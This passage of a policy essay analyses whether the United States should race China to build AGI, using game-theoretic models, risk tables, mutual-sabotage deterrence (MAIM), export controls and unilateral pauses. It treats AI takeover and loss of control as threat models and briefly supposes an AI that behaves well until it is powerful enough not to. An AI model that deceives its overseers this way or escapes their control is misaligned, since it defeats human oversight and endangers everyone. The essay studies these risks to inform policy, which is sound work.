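or at full safety, if this number is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With *μ* = 2, capability matters more and recklessness gains less, so both teams choose full safety.

Information usually makes the race more dangerous. If all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own further. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* = 2.

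| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model. Publishing capabilities can also reduce it when both enmity and *μ* are low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 42 percent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be strong enough to be careful.

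A team with no competitors would choose full safety, so in the first row a second team's entry adds as much as 42 percentage points to the risk. That is far above any threshold in the previous examples. But this result depends on the assumption that enough care makes AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 95 percent even with a careful builder can attribute at most 5 points to competition. Also, a team with full enmity would enter despite the added risk, because it gets nothing from a rival's success.

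A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety to make their systems work in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt that a race would drive safety to zero. It is less reassuring if an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to, because the system would work well in the meantime.

Currie combines this model with Jones's figures for growth and risk. A leader far enough ahead can choose as a lone builder would, using AI for 40 years with a 67 percent chance of survival, because the follower knows that overtaking would be too dangerous. With only half the necessary lead, the leader takes more risk to keep the follower out, and the chance of survival falls to 25 percent. The leader wins in both cases, so the follower's effort only adds to the risk for everyone.

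The United States may have such a lead. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put total US computing power for AI at ten times China's. But nobody has shown how large a lead in real computing power corresponds to the safe lead in Currie's model.

Joining may add little risk when a rival is already extremely reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each further step above the safe level of capability adds no more risk than the one before, and may add less. They find that two evenly matched firms both pause when they are slightly above the safe level, but race when they are far above it.

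### Dangers besides misaligned AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing overlook some of the ways it could go wrong. They list four dangers besides AI takeover. A small group could use aligned AGI to seize power. A country that expects to lose the race could start a war to stop its rival from winning. Many smaller disruptions could together cause a collapse. Competition could also push people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer govern themselves. Solving alignment would not remove any of these four dangers, although aligned AI might help people manage them.

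AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear powers deter one another partly because no attacker can destroy all of its victim's weapons in a first strike. If AI can locate submarines and mobile missiles, striking first becomes more tempting, and a country that merely fears its weapons are exposed may prepare to fire at the first ambiguous warning. Faster military decisions would give leaders less time to discover a mistake. A race would worsen the tension and leave less time to negotiate agreements, though some of this danger would remain if only one country built AGI.

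Racing also weakens some of the safety work meant to make it tolerable. A test that reveals a dangerous system does little good if stopping would put the country too far behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy that hinders public debate about the danger.

Some of these events would fall short of doom, so they don't all belong in *q*₂. A survivable nuclear war would instead reduce the value of winning or losing. Both kinds of event count against joining, but only to the extent that joining makes them more likely.

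Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments in a payoff table. In the original version, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. After they allow for the extra dangers and a smaller prize, racing alone is worth 3 and a mutual race is worth 1. The numbers only rank the outcomes. If the rival races, racing is still better than not racing, by 1 to 0. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, partly because extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. They consider such certainty unrealistic.

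### The more careful builder

A careful country might reduce the risk by joining, because it could finish ahead of a reckless one. Suppose its AI would have a 15 percent chance of causing doom and its rival's a 30 percent chance. If only the first AI matters and the country has an even chance of winning, joining lowers the total risk from 30 to 22.5 percent. Joining is then better even for someone who doesn't care which country wins.

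More generally, joining lowers the risk if the difference in risk between the two projects, multiplied by the country's chance of winning, is larger than the risk the race adds. In this example, joining helps only if the race adds less than 7.5 points. If haste adds 10 points to each project's risk, the total becomes 32.5 percent, slightly higher than if the careful country had stayed out.

Winning must also stop the rival. If the rival builds its own AI a year later, and the two dangers are independent, the total risk is

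1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5%

A company that justifies building AGI by saying it is more careful than its rivals has to explain how finishing first would stop them from building it later. It might use its lead to win stricter rules for everyone or develop safety methods that others copy, but being more careful doesn't guarantee either.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan connects the saviour premium with the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues described in 2016. If five equally safe developers each misjudge their own safety, the one that overestimates it most will be the most willing to go first. A developer's confidence in its own safety is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, particularly among those who have already decided to build.

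### A simulation of the American choice

One commentator simulated the choice between racing China to build AGI and letting China build it alone. The program drew random values for each uncertain quantity many times and averaged the results. It gave extinction a value of 0 and aligned AI from an international consortium a value of about 1. The commentator guessed the averages for the other quantities.

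| Who builds first | Risk of doom | Value if the AI stays under control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1 |

Racing came out slightly ahead, at 0.754 compared with 0.722. The commentator had expected the opposite. Advocating a consortium instead of racing did worse if it had a 10 percent chance of success (0.748) and better if it had a 20 percent chance (0.774). The same averages imply that the two options are equally good at about a 13 percent chance.

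These inputs come close to assuming that joining the race adds no risk. The result implies that the United States won a little over half of the simulated races, so the average risk in a race was about 14.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if China built alone. Greater American care offset the danger from haste, and joining came out ahead because it could win a better outcome. If racing had added another 4 percentage points to each country's risk, staying out would have come out ahead.

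The commentator's own estimates of the extinction risk were also much higher than the simulation's, which were meant to suit a typical reader. The commentator put the risk at about 60 percent, mostly from races, and at 45 percent without a race. With the same prizes, even a race that America was certain to win would be worth only 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, while letting China build alone would be worth 0.55 × 0.85, or about 0.47.

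Readers objected that the program assumed China would certainly finish first if the United States didn't race, although a slower American project might still win, or might lead China to slow down. They also objected that it sampled the two countries' completion dates independently, even though the same technical difficulties would delay both. The commentator linked the dates and reported almost no change in the results. Another reader argued that a country can advocate a consortium and keep racing until its rival signs.

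One critic thought that so many invented numbers gave only an illusion of precision. The commentator replied that any choice relies on probabilities and values, whether or not anyone writes them down. The reply is fair, and writing them down showed which assumption produced the answer. But the difference of 0.03 between racing and not racing is much smaller than the uncertainty about almost every input.

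### What the winner gets

Winning the race is worth most if AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion might turn even a small lead into such an advantage. If the leader's systems make its research ten times as fast, it makes five years' worth of progress in six months, while the follower is still working at the old pace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival. On their imagined scale of capability, an AI at level 30 might dominate a country whose best AI is at level 15, without giving its owner much power over a country at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories take time to build even if AI designs them quickly. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because a follower can train its AI on the leader's published outputs.

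A follower could also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, whose top level can withstand a determined effort by a powerful state. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3. A follower could instead attack the leader's data centres. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the US and China as a single-round game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would produce more economic growth.

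An intelligence explosion might give a government a decisive lead, but it would also make it easier to lose control of the AI, because people would have very little time to check each new system. A government that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Supporters of racing who cite the explosion as a reason to expect a large prize should also count the risk it adds.

Even a winner that keeps its lead and its AI has to decide what to do next. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. China would know that AGI was possible, have a better idea of how to build it, and be under great pressure to catch up. The United States could hack or bomb Chinese projects, share the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern wants supporters of racing to say which option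 they expect a government to choose, and why.

In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had any. Such an attack might have preserved the monopoly, but the government never launched one, and the monopoly ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that America's brief dominance was still long enough to win the Second World War. A temporary lead can therefore be very valuable when a country has an urgent use for it. In peacetime, its value depends on whether the government would take the drastic steps needed to make it permanent.

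A supporter of racing might answer that the United States only needs to prevent China from dominating it, not to dominate anyone itself. A small lead might achieve that. But if small leads aren't decisive, finishing second would not be a disaster.

Doubt about how much winning matters can change the decision. Suppose there is an even chance that victory would be decisive, and that otherwise winning is worth 0.2 and losing −0.2. Winning is then worth 0.6 on average, and losing −0.6. At a total risk of 50 percent, the added risk needed to justify staying out falls from 6.25 points to about 3.6. The adviser who expected an American project to add 5 points should now recommend staying out, even if China is certain to build.

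Victory might also be worth less at home than it first appears. Katzke and Futerman list damage to liberal democracy among the main dangers of racing. If the few officials who command a superintelligence no longer need soldiers, workers or voters, the citizens of the winning country could lose their freedom too. Both countries can also finish a race worse off than they started. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that a country can end a race with more power than China without being better off than if there had been no race.

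### What the loser loses

A person can judge how bad losing would be by imagining that a hostile country is certain to win with an AI it controls. Pressing a button would make their own country win instead, but might kill everyone. The largest chance of extinction at which they would press it, *x*, shows how bad they consider losing compared with winning and extinction. With the payoffs used so far, *x* is 20 percent. Someone who considers losing as bad as extinction would press the button at any chance of extinction below 100 percent.

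The added-risk rule then becomes

*q*₂ − *q*₁ > (1 − *q*₂) × *w* × *x* / (1 − *x*)

The table gives the added risk that justifies staying out, for a country with an even chance of winning.

| Largest acceptable chance of extinction, *x* | Total risk 10% | Total risk 50% | Total risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 2.8 points | 0.28 points |
| 20% | No amount | 6.25 points | 0.63 points |
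| 50% | No amount | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | No amount | No amount | 22.5 points |
| 100% | No amount | No amount | No amount |

For many ordinary citizens, *x* may be low. The commentator who ran the simulation would not give up a tenth of their lifespan to avoid living in a country like present-day China. Currie notes that by 1980, only 35 years after its defeat, Japan's income per person was about 77 percent of America's. If losing meant having 23 percent less to spend than the winners, then on Jones's scale, with logarithmic utility, defeat would lower utility by about 0.26 and death would lower it by 6. That makes *x* only about 4 percent.

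Japan is a hopeful example, however, because the United States wanted a prosperous ally there, and a country with superintelligence might not need allies. Income also doesn't measure freedom or safety, and members of a group that the victor persecutes could lose nearly everything. People often outlived earlier dictatorships, but one that could use AI to watch everyone and put down every revolt might outlast its subjects. Someone who expected permanent misery might even prefer extinction. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes such cases, in which enmity is above 1.

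Government officials have more to lose from defeat than most citizens. They could lose their power, their freedom or their lives, and they may regard the end of the state as almost as bad as the end of the world. If the total risk is 95 percent, officials with an *x* of 90 percent should join a race unless doing so adds more than 22.5 percentage points to the risk. Citizens with an *x* of 10 percent should want them to stay out if joining adds more than 0.28 of a point. Both groups could accept the same forecasts and reason correctly, so a government that races for national survival may be protecting itself by exposing its citizens to a risk they have good reason to reject.

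People in other countries have different interests. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, written by a non-American, asks whether preferring an American victory over a Chinese one is just a result of having more American friends and knowing a similar culture better. Someone who expected to fare equally well under either winner would gain nothing from a second project, and should oppose it if it added any risk.

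## Stopping a rival by threat, sabotage or denial

A government whose rival is building AGI can build its own or stay out, but it can also try to stop the rival. If it can do that without an AGI of its own, it can stay out without having to accept whatever the rival produces, and the case for racing is much weaker. In the 2024 argument over Aschenbrenner's essay, the defender of racing dismissed the idea, arguing that little short of nuclear war would deter China.

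*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that great powers will sabotage any project that threatens their survival. Each side should therefore hesitate to pursue superintelligence alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

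### From espionage to missiles

Suppose China sees the United States about to build superintelligence. China may perish with everyone else if the Americans lose control of it, and may be at their mercy if they keep control. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in this position to start with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. It might then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage the training of the rival's AI. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives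 the rival a chance to back down.

Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* how the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the peace. The argument assumes that China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and that the United States would rather slow its AI development than fight China. If each government knows this about the other, both settle for slower development and neither attacks. But if the United States thinks China is bluffing, it won't slow down, and China will have to fight or give in.

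Under this arrangement, both countries would have to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, allow some checking, and keep their own means of sabotage ready. They would also have to put data centres far from cities, so that a strike killed fewer people, and avoid protecting the data centres too well. Each government would be deliberately leaving a very valuable industry open to attack, which makes sense only if it fears an unchecked rival more than it fears an attack.

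### Why it isn't nuclear deterrence

As Hunter Ash argued, a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but once a rival has built AGI it may be too late to retaliate. MAIM avoids this objection because a country would act while its rival's project is still unfinished.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is closer than the one with MAD but less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do.

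The RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides must always be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not have to meet the conditions for MAD. For example, it doesn't require weapons that survive an attack, and the fear of sabotage can deter a country even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

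They are right about that, but MAIM has demanding conditions of its own. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists conditions from the general theory of deterrence. A government must be able to see when its rival crosses a line, the line must come before the danger, the threat must be believable, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

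### Detecting the project

Large AI projects are hard to hide. Data centres are "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable", according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground.

It is much harder to find out what the computers inside are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that progress can come from better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took far less money and hardware to develop than the leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

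A government can therefore miss a real threat, or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Even good intelligence work would produce many false alarms if real threats were rare. Suppose analysts study 1,000 suspicious projects, of which 50 are attempts to build superintelligence. They flag 90 percent of those 50, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the other 950. That makes 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32 percent of the alarms are right.

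China may be able to learn more about American AI projects than the United States can about Chinese ones. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated inside the Trump White House and found weaknesses at every American AI datacenter. Arnold thinks American spies would have more trouble getting into Chinese laboratories, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. Spying creates a further problem, because an agent who can confirm that a project is dangerous can probably steal its methods too.

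### Agreeing on the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", the stage of an intelligence explosion at which huge numbers of AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. AI systems that write ordinary software could switch to AI research, and superintelligence might follow before a rival noticed and responded. Developers could also reach full automation by handing AI systems a little more of the work each month, with no single step serious enough to justify an attack. A ban on the relevant abilities would be hard to keep narrow, because training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too.

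Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious within minutes, while two governments could argue for a year about whether people still play a real part in a company's research.

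Inspections would help settle such arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't make a believable threat over a line it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the line until the threat has worked. He would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Countries would then lose some useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Someone who puts the risk of doom at 95 percent should think that loss worth accepting, but someone who puts it at 1 percent may not.

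### Being able to disable it

AI development has several weak points. Brookings notes that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can disable a large computer cluster. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon cloud data centres and knocked some American military systems offline. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

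Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue at a slower pace. He has not seen a game in which sabotage or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

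In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. The defender made nearly the same claim in 2024. If this is right, conventional attacks could not end a determined Chinese effort, but the threat of them might still influence China.

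Whether China would ignore it depends on what it stands to lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country that gives up its AI project loses the project, and a country whose rival destroys it loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. Take a rival that sees a 5 percent risk of doom and has the payoffs used so far, with winning worth 1 and doom −9. Building alone is worth 0.5 to it. If sabotage would cost it only a wasted investment of 0.1, trying is worthwhile whenever its chance *g* of getting through satisfies

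*g* × 0.5 > (1 − *g*) × 0.1

which is true above one in six. Sabotage would have to succeed more than five times in six to deter it.

A government could make up for weak sabotage by also threatening punishment, such as sanctions or attacks on other industries. Punishment worth more than 0.5 would deter this rival even if the sabotage always failed. Abecassis expects supporters of MAIM to end up relying on such threats, and he considers them much more dangerous than threats against the project alone. Threats of punishment also work only if the rival can't escape it. Mazarr warns that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

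Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A rival that continues would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less provocative methods. Others could also infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. These are real advantages, but a government that believes superintelligence will kill everyone needs the project to stop.

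### Avoiding a war

A country that wants to sabotage its rival may be deterred by the threat of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expect that choice, China's threat of sabotage won't deter them.

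Fear could also push both sides toward attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that frightened governments will consider sabotage anyway, and that it is safer if they have discussed beforehand what would provoke it. This is a good answer if governments are already that frightened, but Mazarr thinks they aren't. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment gives one country total power. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the contest as gradual. If he is right,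 openly preparing to attack data centres could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise *not* to attack each other's AI projects, while they keep up with each other and protect their data centres and other infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. Both plans address the threat from a hostile country better than the threat from an AI that nobody controls, because a well-protected data centre is also harder to shut down from outside.

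The reaction to one think-tank report suggests that the American and Chinese governments are far from accepting strikes as a normal response. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers how AGI could affect competition between the two countries. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, Stokes says that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. TechRadar's headline presented this as a call to bomb China. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, likened talk of such strikes to terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. The editorial supports Wildeford and Delaney's observation that people regard training AI as legitimate and bombing data centres as outrageous, though it doesn't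 show what China's army would do.

### How a high estimate changes the decision

A government that sees a greater risk of doom has more reason to carry out its threat. Let *a* be the chance that an alarm is right, *s* the chance that a strike stops the project for good, and *K* the expected cost of striking, including the chance of a wider war. If the alarm is right and nobody stops the rival, the government expects to lose (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 9, or 1 + 8*q*. Striking is therefore better when

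*a* × *s* × (1 + 8*q*) > *K*

Suppose that *K* is 1, the expected harm from a one in five chance of a war a little more than half as bad as doom. The table gives the smallest chance of the alarm being correct that would justify a strike. The payoffs and the harm from war are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Risk of doom | If a strike is sure to work | If a strike works half the time |
|---|---|---|
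| 10% | 56% | Never enough |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 95% | 12% | 23% |

A government that relies on the analysts in the earlier example, whose alarms are right 32 percent of the time, should not strike if it puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. If it puts the risk at 95 percent, it should strike, even if the strike is as likely to fail as to succeed. In that case its rival has good reason to believe its threat to strike, provided the rival also believes that the government really puts the risk that high.

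The same government would start many needless wars. If it struck on alarms with a 32 percent chance of being right, about two in three strikes would hit projects that were never a danger. At 12 percent, about seven in eight would. The government also can't check its estimate of the risk. If the true risk were 10 percent, striking on a 32 percent alarm would have an expected benefit of at most 0.32 × 1.8 = 0.58, against a harm of 1.

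The table also assumes that a successful strike ends the project. If the rival rebuilds within a year, the strike only delays the project, which helps only if the risk falls in the meantime. A fall from 95 to 90 percent would be worth 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, again less than the loss from striking. With these payoffs, the risk would have to fall by 12.5 percentage points during that year for the strike to break even, even if the alarm were certain to be right. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre was part of a plan for a worldwide moratorium, in which a strike would enforce a lasting halt.

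### Threatening a rival while building

If the United States threatened China's project while continuing its own, a government that puts the risk of doom at 95 percent would gain almost nothing by carrying out the threat. Its expected payoff is −8.55 if both countries build and −8.5 if it destroys China's project and builds alone. A strike would be worthwhile only if it did less than 0.05 of harm, because the American project would still probably kill everyone. The payoff would be zero if both projects stopped, so the threat makes sense as a way to prevent doom only if the government is willing to stop too.

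A government with a low estimate of the risk gains more from striking its rival and continuing to build AGI. At a 5 percent risk, eliminating the rival raises its payoff from −0.45 to 0.5. But it would then be fighting to win the race, and China would have every reason to see the strike that way. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish sabotage in self-defence from a bid for dominance, which they regard as aggression, and a country that sabotages its rival while still building AGI can't easily claim to be acting only in self-defence.

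Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when countries can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A country that attacks its rival's AGI project while continuing its own would find it very hard to make that promise credibly. But they allow that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could be a better alternative to racing.

MAIM allows a country to build AI while threatening others, as long as both sides stay below an agreed level. The United States could credibly object to a fully automated research programme in China if it let China confirm that it wasn't running one itself. It would also risk more than China in an exchange of strikes on data centres, since almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A country with no such project would have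 fewer AI data centres to lose. It would still need good spies and hackers, and perhaps fairly advanced AI to support them, but not AGI.

### Withholding the chips

Export controls are a milder way to hold a rival back. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, and it has changed the rules several times. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers came to treat chips as the chokepoint for slowing China. As of September 2026, experts still disagreed about whether to restrict China's access to the best chips at all (CNAS 2026).

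Export controls avoid some of the problems of sabotage. A government can refuse a licence without proving that a project is dangerous, and doing so is much less likely to start a war. Controls can also take effect years before a rival gets near superintelligence.

But a developer with fewer chips usually reaches the same point later. Suppose the computing power available to a Chinese developer doubles every year, and controls cut it to a quarter of what it would have been. The developer then reaches any given amount two years late. If better methods also double what each chip can do every year, the developer's effective computing power quadruples annually, and the delay shrinks to one year. To stop the developer permanently, the controls would have to stop this growth, and China is working hard to build its own supply of computing power. It could also steal a finished American model.

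Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, but the gap between the two countries doesn't show how much the controls delayed China, which might have been behind without them. A shortage of chips may also have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which would help them catch up later.

Very effective controls could make an attack more tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China could reach the same conclusion if it fell far enough behind.

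Slowing China also does not by itself slow the United States. If American companies are ahead and keep going at full speed, they will reach dangerous systems just as soon. For someone who expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, the controls help mainly by giving the American government time to pause without losing its lead, and they reduce the danger only if the government uses that time to pause.

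## Restraint by one country and agreements between countries

A government has more options than the two that the defender of racing in the 2024 argument saw as rational: agreeing with its rival that both will refrain, or trying to be first. It can also restrain itself before it has any agreement, and countries that do agree could halt development, build AGI together, or settle for less capable AI. These options require different amounts of trust, and a government's estimate of the risk affects which are worth trying.

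### Going first

During that argument, one participant said that if the US government believes AI could end the world, it should set up a national commission before starting international talks. The commission would check AI systems and training runs for safety and could ban them. China might then set up something similar, and the two commissions could lead to an international one. If the US skips this step, Chinese negotiators can fairly ask why it wants their cooperation without restricting its own companies. They may conclude that it doesn't believe its own warnings and only wants an advantage.

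A ban is a more convincing signal than a speech about extinction, because a government that doesn't believe its own warnings is unlikely to stop its leading companies from training their next models. In a stag hunt, where each country refrains only if it expects the other to, that signal could lead both to refrain. Domestic rules would also help later talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments can't warn each other of serious AI incidents until each requires its own companies to report them.

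Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks no signal should be necessary. In another online discussion, he called it a mistake to suppose that either country would give up AGI only as part of a deal. He argued that an uncontrollable AGI would take power from both the American government and the Chinese Communist Party, so each has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building one. Once both have done so, they share an interest in stopping everyone else. He thinks this hasn't happened because leaders don't yet understand the danger, and he compares the people who reassure them to the tobacco industry.

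A commenter replied that each country would pause if, and only if, it could confirm that the other had paused. Another answered that leaders who truly expected AGI to kill them would stop whatever the other side did. Tegmark's argument works best for leaders who think control is impossible, because they would give up nothing by refraining. Leaders who think their own engineers have a fair chance of controlling AGI may want to take the risk if they expect their rival to. They would still refrain, even without an agreement, if a second project added enough danger, as it would if each country's AI were a separate threat.

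The usual fear about a pause by one country is that a rival would exploit it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate how quickly a pause by one country would fail.

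But a country that is ahead can pause for less time than its lead and see what its rival does. Suppose that, as before, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race, and a trial pause lowers this to 65 percent if the rival keeps going. If the rival stops too, the halt lasts and both countries get zero. The table gives the smallest chance of the rival stopping that would justify the pause.

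| Risk of doom | Leader's payoff from racing on | Loss if the rival ignores the pause | Chance of a lasting halt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.29 | Never enough |
| 10% | −0.36 | 0.27 | 43% |
| 50% | −4.20 | 0.15 | 3.4% |
| 95% | −8.52 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

At a 50 percent risk, the leader should try a pause even if it thinks the rival will probably ignore it. At 10 percent, it needs fairly good reason to expect the rival to pause too, and below about 6 percent it would rather win the race than have both countries stop. These payoffs are invented, and the table leaves out any safety research that the pause makes possible. It also assumes that the leader can pause only once, because a leader that pauses again every time its rival hesitates will eventually lose its lead.

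### Whether China is racing

The chance that China would respond depends partly on what it wants. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who argued the same year that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, he writes, but almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story. Many who do promote it stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

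In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reached a similar judgement. It says that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. It also says that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. The paper only weakly confirms Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because it relies on him for its main conclusion and two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. They warn that China could still feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it is already racing.

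Other evidence is harder to interpret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of the American H200 chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. A country that wanted a strong AI industry and independence from American suppliers would do all of this, whether or not it was aiming for superintelligence. A secret project, meanwhile, would not show up in public behaviour.

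China's intentions also matter less to the danger of an American pause than people on both sides tend to assume. If American companies stop advancing, a Chinese company can catch up just by continuing its ordinary work. If China isn't racing, there is reason to hope that Beijing would restrain its companies once Washington had restrained its own, but not to expect those companies to stop by themselves.

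### An agreement to halt

An agreement would remove the need to guess how a rival will respond. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft when there were few concrete proposals, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since developed the idea much further.

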